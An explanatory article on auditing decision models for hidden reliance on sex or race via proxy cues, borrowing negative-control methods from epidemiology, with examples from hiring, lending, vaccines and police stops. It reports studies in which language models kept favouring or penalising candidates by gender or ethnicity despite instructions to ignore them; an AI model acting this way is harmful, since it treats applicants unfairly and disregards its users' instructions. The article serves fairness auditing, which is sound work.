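# Detecting hidden reliance on forbidden features with negative controls

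## What hidden reliance is and what a negative control does

Hidden reliance is a model's use of an attribute that its developers withheld from it or told it to ignore. The attribute is usually one that law or policy keeps out of the decision, such as race or sex, and it reaches the model through correlated information, such as a first name, dialect or postcode. A negative control is a comparison in which no effect should appear. Epidemiologists use negative controls to check whether something other than the supposed cause is producing their results. Someone auditing a model for hidden reliance faces a similar problem, because two groups can receive different decisions for several reasons at once.

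### A screener with no sex field

In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained a model on résumés from a corpus of 709,000 sent to eight American IT firms. The model takes a résumé and some details of the job and predicts whether the applicant got a callback. The firms had recorded each applicant's self-reported gender, but the model does not receive it. From here on, sex is the forbidden attribute A, the résumé and job details are the model's inputs X, and the predicted callback is its decision D.

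Deleting the field left a lot of information about A in X. To measure how much, Parasurama and Sedoc trained separate classifiers to predict gender from the text. They first paired men's and women's résumés with similar experience, degrees and skills, so that a classifier could not succeed just by recognizing occupations. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a random man's. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A simple model based on word counts scored 0.85 on the intact text. After Parasurama and Sedoc removed names, email addresses, words such as "waitress" and all hobbies, it still scored 0.75, and BigBird, a language model that reads words in context, scored 0.82 on the same text. Words like "scout" and "forklift" still suggested a man, and words like "Wellesley" and "preschool"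 suggested a woman. Each of these words is a proxy cue, an input that carries information about the forbidden attribute.

Further deletion lowered the AUROC to 0.54 once 40,000 predictive features were gone, but Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the classifier on the reduced text, and a retrained one might have found more signal. The screener also began to lose accuracy once deletion had pushed the AUROC below about 0.7. This is unsurprising, because forklift experience is both a cue to sex and a qualification for some jobs.

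Amazon ran into this with a hiring tool. Its engineers had been building the tool, which gave applicants one to five stars, since 2014 (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters). According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company learned in 2015 that the tool discriminated on the basis of résumé terms and edited it to treat terms related to women as neutral. Amazon had given up the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out that the tool would learn another way to discriminate.

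The classifier results show encoding, which means that someone can predict an attribute, here sex, from the model's inputs, internal states or outputs. They do not show reliance, which means that the decision changes because of information about the attribute. A model can contain such information and give it no weight. But if past recruiters favoured men, a cue to sex helps predict whom they called back, so training a screener on their callbacks will tend to give that cue weight.

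With a large language model, there may be no field to delete, and an employer's easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the forbidden feature. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10 under matched male and female names. Female names raised the score by 0.162 points on average. When the researchers told the models to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender", the advantage was still 0.137 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Redacting the name removed nearly the whole effect, but the name was the only difference between the paired résumés, so the design more or less guaranteed that result. The researchers also tried only one wording of the instruction.

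Other wordings have worked better in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used four different anti-bias instructions and found little bias with the simple prompts from earlier studies. When they added realistic detail, such as the company's name and culture or a demand for the top 10% of candidates, interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The models also inferred race from a college affiliation on a résumé without a name.

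An auditor also cannot assume the direction of the reliance. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 work records, each presented in male and female versions. The estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, partly because of adjectives like "decisive" and "empathetic" that the researchers had deliberately attached to the two versions. The résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) had no names, only languages, hobbies, volunteering and activities that the researchers had chosen to signal ethnicity and sex. Eighteen models favoured the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

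### Confounding

These experimenters could show a model the same candidate twice. An auditor often has only decision records, which are logged cases and decisions that the auditor can read but not rerun. Each applicant appears in them once, with one sex and one history. The obvious test, comparing the rates at which the model recommends men and women, can suggest that the model relies on sex when it doesn't, or miss that reliance when it does.

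Suppose a screener recommends 60% of applicants with a strong portfolio and 20% of the others, regardless of sex, and the log that the auditor receives omits the portfolios. If half of the men and 30% of the women have strong portfolios, the screener recommends 40% of the men and 32% of the women, an eight-point gap with no reliance on sex. Now suppose the shares are reversed, so that half of the women and 30% of the men have strong portfolios, and the screener lowers every woman's chance of being recommended by eight percentage points. It then recommends 32% of each group, and comparing the rates does not reveal its reliance on sex. The portfolios are hidden qualifications, U, which are legitimate grounds for the decision that the model can read but the auditor cannot.

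Epidemiologists know a close relative of this problem as confounding. Two things move together because a third thing affects both, and an observer who cannot see the third mistakes the association for an effect. A small causal graph shows the structure, with each arrow running from a cause to what it affects:

```
        U
      ↙   ↘
    A  →   D
```

In a vaccine study, A would be whether a person got the vaccine, D whether the person died, and U the person's underlying health. People in failing health may skip the vaccine and are also more likely to die. Vaccination and survival will then be correlated even if the vaccine has no effect and the bottom arrow is missing. The usual remedy is to measure U and compare people with similar values of it, but this is impossible if nobody recorded U.

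### A habit from the laboratory

Laboratory scientists check for hidden causes by running a version of the experiment that should have no effect. A biologist who thinks a compound kills bacteria will also treat a dish with the same solution minus the compound. If the bacteria die in that dish too, something else is killing them, perhaps the solvent or a contaminated pipette. The biologist can conclude this without knowing in advance what the other cause might be. Another version of the check keeps the treatment but measures a result that the treatment could not produce.

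*Negative Controls: A Tool for Detecting Confounding and Bias in Observational Studies* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) extended this practice to studies in which nobody assigns the treatment. Its framework has two kinds of control. A control outcome, W, replaces the outcome in the main comparison, and a control exposure, Z, replaces the exposure, epidemiologists' term for the supposed cause. The newest guidance on the subject, *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), restates this framework.

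Either kind must meet two conditions. Under the no-effect condition, the exposure A cannot affect a control outcome, even indirectly, and a control exposure cannot affect the outcome D. Under the shared-bias condition, the hidden causes that distort the main comparison must also distort the control comparison. A variable that meets only the first condition is no use for detecting confounding. For example, neither vaccination nor health affects the last digit of a person's telephone number, so the digit would be unrelated to vaccination even in a study badly confounded by health.

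The arithmetic is short if effects simply add up, as Shi (2022), in *An Introduction to Negative Control and Proximal Causal Learning*, sets it out. Let τ be the true effect of A on D and g the strength of the link between U and A. Let b be the effect of U on D, and c its effect on W. Then

- the association between A and D is τ + gb, the true effect plus the confounding;
- the association between A and W is gc, since A has no effect on W.

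If the shared-bias condition fails because U does not affect W, then c is zero and the control result is zero however large gb is. If the no-effect condition fails, A adds its own effect to the second line, which can raise a false alarm or cancel a true one. When both conditions hold, a nonzero result means that g is not zero and the main comparison is confounded. The result shows the direction of the confounding if b and c have the same sign, but shows its size only if b and c are equal. Correcting the estimate when they differ requires further assumptions and, in the approach Shi describes, a control exposure as well as the control outcome.

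No test can confirm the shared-bias condition, so researchers have to rely mostly on subject knowledge, which they rarely explain. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of the papers explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison, and 43.5% did not specify what type of bias the control was meant to address.

### Deaths before the influenza season

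The best-known control outcome comes from a dispute over influenza vaccination in old people. Many cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, had found that those vaccinated were about 50% less likely to die in winter. But influenza causes only about 5% of winter deaths, according to *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people*, so the vaccine seemed to prevent ten times as many deaths as the disease caused.

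Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, tested for bias by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in three periods. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years. The outcome D was death during the influenza season, and the control outcome W was death before the season. An influenza vaccine should not prevent deaths when there is hardly any influenza, but poor health raises the risk of death in any month. The table gives the relative risks (the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people) with 95% confidence intervals.

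| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

A protective vaccine should make the biggest difference while the virus is circulating. But the vaccinated had their greatest advantage before it circulated, when their risk of death was 61% lower, and the advantage shrank over time. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy old people were more likely to get the vaccine, and that this alone could account for the whole association during the season. They also made the standard adjustment for illnesses in the patients' diagnosis codes, which moved the estimates *further* from no effect in every period. The codes did not capture whatever made up U, and without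 the negative control the adjusted estimates would have looked more reliable than the unadjusted ones.

The finding does not mean that the vaccine was useless, because the control is much better evidence that confounding exists than of how much there was. If we assume that the bias multiplies the risk by the same factor in every period, we can try to correct for it by division. Dividing the in-season figure by the pre-season one gives 0.56/0.39, or 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. Dividing by the post-season figure gives 0.76, which would mean that the vaccine lowered the risk by 24%. The results differ because the bias evidently faded over the months, so neither period gives its size during the season.

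*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, recounts objections to both conditions. Hak and colleagues suggested that some influenza circulates in the months around the season and that its effect on mortality lasts for months after the illness, in which case the vaccine could affect W. That might explain some advantage outside the season, but it is hard to see how a little early influenza could produce a larger advantage than the epidemic itself. Nichol and colleagues objected to the explanation based on U. They argued that vaccination was common among frail patients, so a frail, unvaccinated group was unlikely to explain the off-season figures. But when Wong and colleagues reanalysed a cohort with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts people towards vaccination more or less at random, the off-season effects disappeared, roughly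 as one would expect if differences in health had produced them.

### The father's smoking

A control exposure replaces the suspected cause instead of the outcome. Children whose mothers smoked in pregnancy differ from other children in many ways, and some of the differences may come from the family's genes or circumstances rather than from smoke reaching the womb. The father's smoking can serve as Z because it is associated with much the same family background but has no direct route to the fetus.

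*Do natural experiments have an important future*, a review of such designs, reports that in ALSPAC, a British birth cohort, the mother's smoking was associated with shorter and lighter babies, but the father's was not. That pattern supports an effect in the womb. For ADHD, the associations with the father's smoking were as strong as those with the mother's, even in families where the mother did not smoke. If the father's smoking does not itself affect ADHD, something the parents share explains these associations.

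Smokers tend to have partners who smoke, so Z can be associated with the outcome only because it is associated with A. The remedy is to include both exposures in the same analysis and see how much of the control's association remains. *Prenatal exposure to maternal smoking and offspring DNA methylation across the lifecourse* gives an example from the same cohort. The outcome was methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at one site in umbilical cord blood. The mother's smoking was associated with a 6.1% reduction in methylation, which became 5.6% after adjustment for the partner's smoking. The partner's smoking was associated with a 2.1% reduction, which fell to 0.01% after adjustment for the mother's, so almost all of its apparent effect reflected the mother's smoking.

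The father is still not a perfect control. *Simulations and directed acyclic graphs* notes that his smoking may affect the child through his sperm quality, through the air the mother breathes, or after the birth. Any of these effects would break the no-effect condition. *The effect of maternal pre-/early-pregnancy BMI and pregnancy smoking and alcohol* notes that the shared-bias condition requires confounding to have a similar direction and size for both parents. It also notes that pregnant women may underreport their smoking because of the stigma, while fathers have less reason to.

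### When the outcome is a decision

In the screener example, A is sex and D is the recommendation. Suppose the employer had also given every applicant a skills test, and people who could not see the names had marked it before the screener ran. The screener's treatment of sex cannot have affected the marks, and the skills they measure should also influence the recommendation, so the marks look like a candidate for W. If men and women differ on the test, some or all of the gap in recommendations may come from skill.

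This reverses a control's usual role. Jackson and colleagues found an association where there should have been none, which cast doubt on a vaccine's claimed benefit. An auditor is testing for reliance itself, so the same kind of association casts doubt on an accusation of reliance. If men and women do equally well on a test, that result strengthens the accusation only to the extent that the test measures the skills the screener rewards.

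The vaccine graph also has to change before it can be applied to hiring. Poor health can make a person skip a vaccine, but an applicant's qualifications cannot affect their sex. If the two are correlated, the correlation must come from something else, such as schooling, earlier discrimination or differences in who applies, and it is not obvious that an auditor should treat all of these as innocent. Epidemiologists also use "bias" to mean an error in an estimate, while most people who complain about a hiring model mean unfair treatment. When the "outcome" is a model's decision, would a negative control reveal a flaw in the auditor's comparison or the model's use of the forbidden attribute?

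## Stating what counts as reliance

A negative control reveals a flaw in the auditor's comparison. How much the flaw matters depends on what the auditor was using the comparison to claim, and audits often slide between three claims:

- outcomes differ by group, so that the model recommends a larger share of men than of women, for example;
- the model's inputs, internal states or outputs encode the attribute;
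- the model relies on the attribute, so that a change in its signal changes the decision.

Reliance on an attribute and a difference in outcomes each imply that the attribute is encoded to some degree, since decisions can't vary with an attribute that isn't encoded at all. But encoding doesn't imply reliance or a difference in outcomes, and either of those can occur without the other.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) show this in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* with a bank that knows each applicant's postcode. Two postcodes are mostly white and two are mostly Black. If the bank lends in one white and one Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburbs, its data encode race but its lending rule does not use it. A bank can also hide its use of race. In a simplified version of another of their cases, half of the applicants in every postcode are keen to borrow. The bank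 makes offers to the keen applicants in the white postcodes and to the indifferent ones in the Black postcodes, who will mostly turn the money down. Half of each group gets an offer, so offer rates do not differ by race, although every decision depends on it. The earlier screener is the reverse case, because its gap in outcomes came entirely from applicants' portfolios.

Some proposals define proxy discrimination by outcomes alone. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* proposes that the law presume discrimination when the mutual information between a model's decision and a protected characteristic exceeds a ceiling. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. If a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, the mutual information is 0.278 bits, well above the 0.1 that Swisher offers as a possible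 ceiling. Swisher argues that whether a decision-maker "used" the characteristic is the wrong question. That position is coherent if the aim is to reduce disparities, but the masking bank would score zero. A ceiling of 0.1 would also allow some large disparities. With equal numbers of men and women, a model that recommends 90% of the men and 60% of the women scores only 0.091 bits. That model would still fail the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of disparate impact.

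### Proxy use

Datta and colleagues look for reliance inside the model. They treat the model as a program and split it into a component C, which computes something from the inputs X, and a remainder, which turns C and X into the decision D. The program has "proxy use" of A if some component is associated with A and influences D.

Their measure of association is

d(C, A) = 1 − [H(C|A) + H(A|C)] / H(C, A)

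where H(C|A) is the uncertainty about C that remains for someone who knows A, H(A|C) is the reverse, and H(C, A) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 if C and A are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Prediction has to work in both directions because, with enough inputs, almost any attribute is predictable from all of them together, and a one-way test would condemn most models. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, illustrates the difference with a gym. A locker number reveals which changing room someone used, and so their sex, but sex does not predict one locker among many. The locker number is therefore a weak proxy by this measure, while the changing room, which a program could compute from the number, is a strong one.

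To measure influence, the auditor draws two people at random and replaces the first person's value of C with the second's, leaving the first person's other inputs unchanged. The influence, ι, is the probability that this changes D. The program has proxy use at thresholds ε and δ if some component has a d of at least ε and an ι of at least δ.

This definition requires access to the program. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on the function from inputs to decisions can satisfy four plausible requirements at once, including that any influential use of A itself should count and that a model whose inputs are independent of A should never count. The drawback of using the program is that the verdict can depend on how it is written. That is tolerable for the decision trees and regressions they studied, but what should count as a component of a large neural network is far from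 obvious. Their search can also miss many weak proxies that matter only together.

Even a clear finding does not settle whether the use is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that decision to a "normative judgment oracle", a person or institution that rules on each case. The companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), says the aim is for systems to "simulate ignorance". Its example is the retailer Target, which predicted customers' pregnancies from their shopping. Under this aim, such a company may still be able to make the prediction, but it must market its products as if it could not.

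### Intervening on a proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a practical difficulty. Nobody can assign people a sex or race at random, but it is possible to change a name or at least to reason about changing a field of study. They therefore pick a proxy and consider what would happen if someone set its value. If X₁ is the proxy cue, a model shows no proxy discrimination based on X₁ when

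P(D | do(X₁ = x)) = P(D | do(X₁ = x′)) for all values x and x′.

The "do" means setting X₁ from outside and letting everything X₁ affects change with it, whereas the influence measure ι holds the other inputs fixed.

A linear example shows what follows. Let X₂ be another input that X₁ partly causes:

- X₁ = αA + noise
- X₂ = γA + βX₁ + noise
- score = λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂

Setting X₁ to x adds (λ₁ + λ₂β)x to the score, so the model passes when λ₁ = −λ₂β. A model can therefore pass while using the cue directly, if the direct weight cancels the cue's effect through X₂. A model with no direct weight on the cue can still fail, because the cue can affect the score through X₂. A model that passes may also depend on A, because its score contains λ₂γA and the test covers only the proxy that the auditor chose.

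### One rule and two verdicts

The two definitions disagree in a hiring example adapted from *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024). All numbers are invented. Equal numbers of men and women apply for programming jobs, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have a computer science degree, X₁. Every applicant has either two or four years of programming experience from outside a degree, each equally likely regardless of sex or education. A degree adds two years of experience, and X₂ is the total. The screener subtracts two years from each graduate's total, then recommends every applicant with at least three years remaining.

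This rule recommends half of the men and half of the women. The association between the degree and sex is d = 0.16. Substituting another applicant's degree status changes the decision a quarter of the time, because two random applicants differ in degree status half the time and the substitution changes the decision in half of those cases. If the auditor has set ε and δ at 0.1, the rule has proxy use. But it passes the intervention test, because if everyone had the degree, everyone would have two more years of experience, the screener would subtract those years, and it would still recommend half.

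Now suppose the screener stops subtracting and recommends anyone with at least three years in total. It no longer uses the degree, and no component of the rule has an association with sex above 0.06. The table compares the two versions.

| Rule | Recommended | Proxy use at ε = δ = 0.1 | Share recommended if nobody or everybody had the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total years, less two for graduates | 50% of men, 50% of women | Yes | 50% or 50% |
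| Total years | 90% of men, 60% of women | No | 50% or 100% |

Neither verdict on the subtracting rule settles whether it relies on sex. The substitution removes the degree but holds total experience fixed, and a person with four years and no degree has more outside experience than a graduate with four years. The substitution therefore changes a qualification along with the cue. The screener may use the degree only to interpret the years. In the other rule, the extra two years are real experience, which an employer might reasonably value.

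Both definitions omit the reason for the use. Tschantz surveys the meanings writers have given "proxy discrimination" and breaks them into elements, including a variable's capacity to stand in for the attribute, the model's use of the variable, and a resulting difference in outcomes. A stricter element, drawn from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, requires that the model use the variable *because* it can stand in for the attribute. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele shows why this element is needed. The test result is associated with race and strongly influences any sensible prediction of sickle-cell anaemia, so it meets the capacity and use elements, but it would be odd to call that prediction racial discrimination.

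Tschantz concludes that no set of these elements is clearly necessary and sufficient. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* goes further and argues that no technical property makes a variable a racial proxy. American courts have given the label to geographic location and ancestry but refused it to certain hairstyles heavily associated with race.

The most useful measure of hidden reliance is how much D changes when the signal of A changes and the legitimate qualifications stay the same. Before looking at any results, an auditor should write down which cues carry the signal, what counts as a qualification, and how large a change matters.

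### What the law counts

American discrimination law has two main categories, and neither quite matches reliance. Disparate treatment generally requires intent or an explicit classification. Disparate impact involves a neutral practice that disproportionately affects a protected group, and an employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. Swisher recounts the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening platform and got none. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his disparate impact claims were still pending in 2026.

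Federal support for disparate impact has shrunk. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to drop its disparate impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed the "effects test", which dated from 1977, from its main regulation on credit discrimination. The bureau maintains that the credit statute never allowed disparate impact claims, but a former official told Bloomberg that courts may well reject the change (Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*). Such claims remain available under the employment and housing statutes and some state laws. The credit rule therefore matters most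 for unsecured lending, such as credit cards, and much less for mortgages (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

EU law comes closer to reliance because direct discrimination there requires no intent. It is also harder to defend, since a defendant can justify indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, but can almost never justify direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for showing that a model discriminates directly through a proxy:

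- proxy capacity: the model contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that has an "inextricable link" to the protected characteristic;
- proxy use: applying that criterion had a significant influence on the worse treatment that the person received.

The capacity test is demanding. British courts look for exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In their classic case, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so only men could be disadvantaged. The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat looser. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs could discriminate directly on grounds of religion, although some people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a deterministic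 link, in which the criterion would not have applied to the person if they had lacked the characteristic.

Average measures of association can miss such a link. In a US census dataset that Weerts and colleagues analysed, the mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who set ε at 0.3 would not have flagged relationship as a proxy for sex, even though 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were men.

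Most proxy cues in a résumé have only a statistical link to sex or race. An auditor could prove that a screener marks down applicants for such cues and still have only an indirect discrimination claim, which the employer may be able to justify. Weerts and colleagues also warn that a model may pass both tests and still discriminate directly in some other way.

### The graph of an audit

An audit of a model needs a different causal graph from the vaccine studies:

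```
   A   →   U   →   W
     ↘   ↙
       X
       ↓
       D
```

The only arrow into D comes from X, because the model computes its decision only from its inputs and possibly some random numbers. Even if A is not an input, it affects X through proxy cues. U affects X through whatever the applicant's file reveals about their qualifications. W is a control outcome, such as the skills test.

A common check fails under this structure. An auditor who has every input might compare men and women with identical X, or run a regression that adjusts for all of X. If the regression is flexible enough, the remaining association between A and D will be zero, even if the model decides entirely by first name, because first name is part of X. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, calls this regression test brittle for the same reason. The auditor has to adjust for qualifications but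 not for the signal.

The arrow from A to U creates a second problem. U was a confounder in the vaccine studies, but if sex affects qualifications, for example through schooling, U is a mediator, a step on the causal path from A to D. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect of A. However, the audit is about the effect of the *signal* of sex in X, and for that effect U is again a confounder, because A affects both the signal and the qualifications.

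The same distinction keeps the control outcome usable. If sex (A) affects skills and skills affect the test mark (W), then A affects W, and the no-effect condition fails as the vaccine researchers would state it. The condition can still hold if the exposure is the signal that the model reads, because the markers did not see the names. A difference in W would then cast doubt on the comparison of recommendation rates, but it would not show whether the model also uses the signal.

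Whether to adjust for U is partly a normative choice. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if A influences it in a way that the auditor accepts as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men but applied to more competitive departments. Adjusting for department made women's rate slightly higher than men's. This adjustment is right for judging whether departments treated similar applicants alike, but it would be wrong for judging the university as a whole if the university had steered women towards the more competitive departments.

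The auditor cannot make this choice from data alone, and often cannot even use data to determine what the choice implies. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two causal processes that generate identical records, including the best possible model's predictions. Suppose the auditor accepts one particular feature as legitimate. In one process, the predictions depend on A only through that feature, while in the other some of the dependence bypasses it. No statistic computed from the records can distinguish the two processes.

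Holding U fixed is the right choice for the narrow question of reliance, but someone still has to decide what U includes. One employer might treat a career break after childbirth as missing experience, and another as a sign of the applicant's sex. This decision affects what any estimate of reliance means, however good the statistics are.

### What each level of access leaves unmeasured

Auditors differ in what they can do to a model, and this changes the job of a negative control.

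| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unmeasured | What a negative control could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records only | Compare logged decisions across groups | Hidden qualifications, and any inputs missing from the log | The groups differ in something that also affects the decision, so the comparison is confounded |
| Ability to query | Change an input and rerun the model | Whether the edit changed only the signal of A, and the effect of cues that nobody edited | The model responds as strongly to edits that do not signal A |
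| Internals or retraining | Alter a component, or train the model again on changed data | What else the component does, and whether the altered model resembles the one in use | Altering something unrelated to A changes decisions as much |

Internal access lets an auditor test whether an encoded attribute affects decisions, but it does not reveal which qualifications are legitimate.

An auditor who can query the system freely can take one résumé, choose at random which version of a cue to insert, and compare the decisions. Random assignment removes ordinary confounding because the cue cannot be associated with the qualifications, so the auditor doesn't need a control outcome to look for differences between the groups. It is still uncertain, however, what the edit changed.

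Researchers who test human decision-makers have long faced this problem. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. They matched the testers on age and education, dressed them alike and gave them scripts. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. Ayres and Siegelman did not match accents, and the chapter defends this choice by arguing that accent is part of what people understand by race. If accent is instead a separate characteristic, the experiment changed two things at once.

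In another experiment described in the chapter, Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only the names on fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal, a difference equivalent to eight more years of experience. Critics replied that employers might have been reacting to unfamiliar names or inferring social class, although the researchers presented evidence against both explanations. A control edit that replaces a common white-sounding name with a rare one could test the unfamiliarity explanation directly. If callbacks fell by as much as they did for the Black-sounding names, unfamiliarity alone could explain the gap.

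## Choosing control outcomes and control exposures for decision records

An auditor who has only decision records must find controls among the variables already recorded about the same applicants, such as an exam mark or an answer on a later form. A log may contain dozens of these variables, but most will fail one of the two conditions.

The work can follow five steps. The auditor should finish the first four before looking at any control results, because it is easy to find a reason to discard an inconvenient control afterwards.

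1. List everything the model could read and cross off whatever the log also contains. The legitimate grounds for a decision that remain are the hidden qualifications, U.
2. Propose a control outcome W, a control exposure Z, or both.
3. Check the no-effect and shared-bias conditions for each control and write down the reasoning.
4. Fix the direction in which confounding should move the control, and a null range, meaning the results that are close enough to zero to count as no association.
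5. Rerun the main analysis with the control in place. W replaces D as the outcome, or Z joins A as an exposure. The applicants, the adjustments and the statistical model stay the same.

The null range should depend on how much bias would matter in the main comparison. In the earlier notation, hidden qualifications add gb to the gap in decisions and gc to the gap in the control outcome. If a bias of two points in the decisions would matter, and U moves W half as much as it moves D, then a one-point gap in W would be a warning, so the null range is −1 to 1. To report no association, the auditor needs a confidence interval that lies inside that range. If about half of the applicants pass an exam, records on 1,000 men and 1,000 women give a 95% interval that extends 4.4 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to one point either side takes records on about 19,000 of each.

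### An exam as the control outcome

The anonymously marked skills test from the earlier hiring example is a strong candidate for W. The no-effect condition holds if the markers could not tell the applicants' sex. The auditor can check this by asking some of the markers to guess it. If they do better than chance, perhaps because of handwriting or a remark in an essay answer, the same clues may have affected the marks.

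The shared-bias condition requires the exam to cover skills that the model rewards. Within each sex, applicants with higher marks should get more recommendations. If they don't, the exam probably measures something that the screener doesn't use. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the exam might cover skills on which men and women are equal and miss the ones on which they differ.

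If the model takes the exam mark as an input, the mark is no longer a useful control. The auditor can now see this qualification, so the main analysis should adjust for it. That adjustment makes the gap in marks zero by construction, so the auditor needs a different W for whatever is still hidden.

The table applies both conditions to this exam and to some other variables that an employer's records might contain.

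| Candidate | No-effect condition | Shared-bias condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marked without names before the screening | Holds if markers cannot infer sex | Holds as far as the exam covers what the model rewards | Usable as W |
| Manager's rating after a year in the job | Fails, because the manager knows the employee's sex | Plausible, but only people who were hired have a rating | Reject |
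| Sex stated on a form after the decision | Holds if the form never reached the model | Plausible, because it goes along with the same differences in qualifications | Usable as Z, with care |
| Photograph in the application file | Unknown until the auditor sees the model's exact input | Plausible | Reject unless the model did not receive it |

### A signal that arrives too late

Epidemiologists often build a control exposure by measuring the same exposure at a different time from the one being studied. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* (Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith, 2017) lists several examples. To study whether smoking in pregnancy harms a child's breathing, researchers have used the mother's smoking after pregnancy as the control. It reflects much the same family circumstances but cannot have reached the child in the womb.

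Many employers ask applicants to state their sex and ethnicity on a monitoring form. If applicants fill it in after the screening, their answers cannot have affected the decision. But the answers will still be associated with the decision if the model relies on an input that reflects sex or ethnicity, such as a first name. As with the father's smoking, the auditor has to include both that input and the form answer in one analysis.

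Suppose a model sees first names but no other cue to race, and an auditor compares Black and white applicants who are all named Jordan. If the white Jordans get more interviews, the model cannot be responding to race, because it cannot tell the two groups apart. The groups must differ in their hidden qualifications, so a comparison between typically white and typically Black names is probably confounded too.

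This reasoning fails if the model's input contains other cues. The model may treat the two groups of Jordans differently because of their postcodes or colleges, and the association with the form would then reflect reliance, not confounding. The control is therefore easiest to interpret when the input is a short table of known fields. With a free-text résumé, the auditor can rarely list all the cues.

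The auditor also has to show that Z lies outside X. A model may process a whole file, including attachments a human recruiter might never open, and any part of its input may affect the result. Even a column labelled "for monitoring only" may reach the model, because the employer's software might join the monitoring database to the application before scoring, or score an applicant again after the form arrives. Someone who applied last year may already have a form on file. The best evidence is a timestamped copy of the exact input the model received. Without that, the auditor has to trace how the data reached the model, and if the trace is incomplete, Z should not count as a control.

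### The veil of darkness

Researchers who study police stops have a similar problem. A log shows the race of the drivers whom officers stopped but not of those they let pass, so it is hard to know what the racial make-up of the stops would be without discrimination. In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway proposed a way around this, now known as the veil of darkness test. Officers find it harder to see a driver's race after dark, so if race influences whom they stop, Black drivers should make up a smaller share of stops in darkness than in daylight.

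Different people drive at noon and at midnight, so the test compares stops at the same time of the evening, when it is light in summer and dark in winter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black drivers account for 31% of stops between 6 and 7 p.m. in daylight and 24% in darkness. The figure for darkness depends on who is on the road at that hour, how they drive and where the police patrol, but little on the driver's visible race. This makes the stops in darkness a negative control for the stops in daylight, and the seven-point difference suggests that officers used race. Sanderson and colleagues' list includes a study with the same structure, in which researchers checked whether non-swimmers also fell ill when bacteria levels in the water rose, to find out whether the bacteria made swimmers ill.

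The veil of darkness test can raise a false alarm if the mix of drivers or their behaviour changes with the seasons. It can also miss discrimination, because streetlights let officers see some drivers at night and an officer may infer race from the car or the neighbourhood, which darkness does not hide. These two effects shrink the difference between daylight and darkness.

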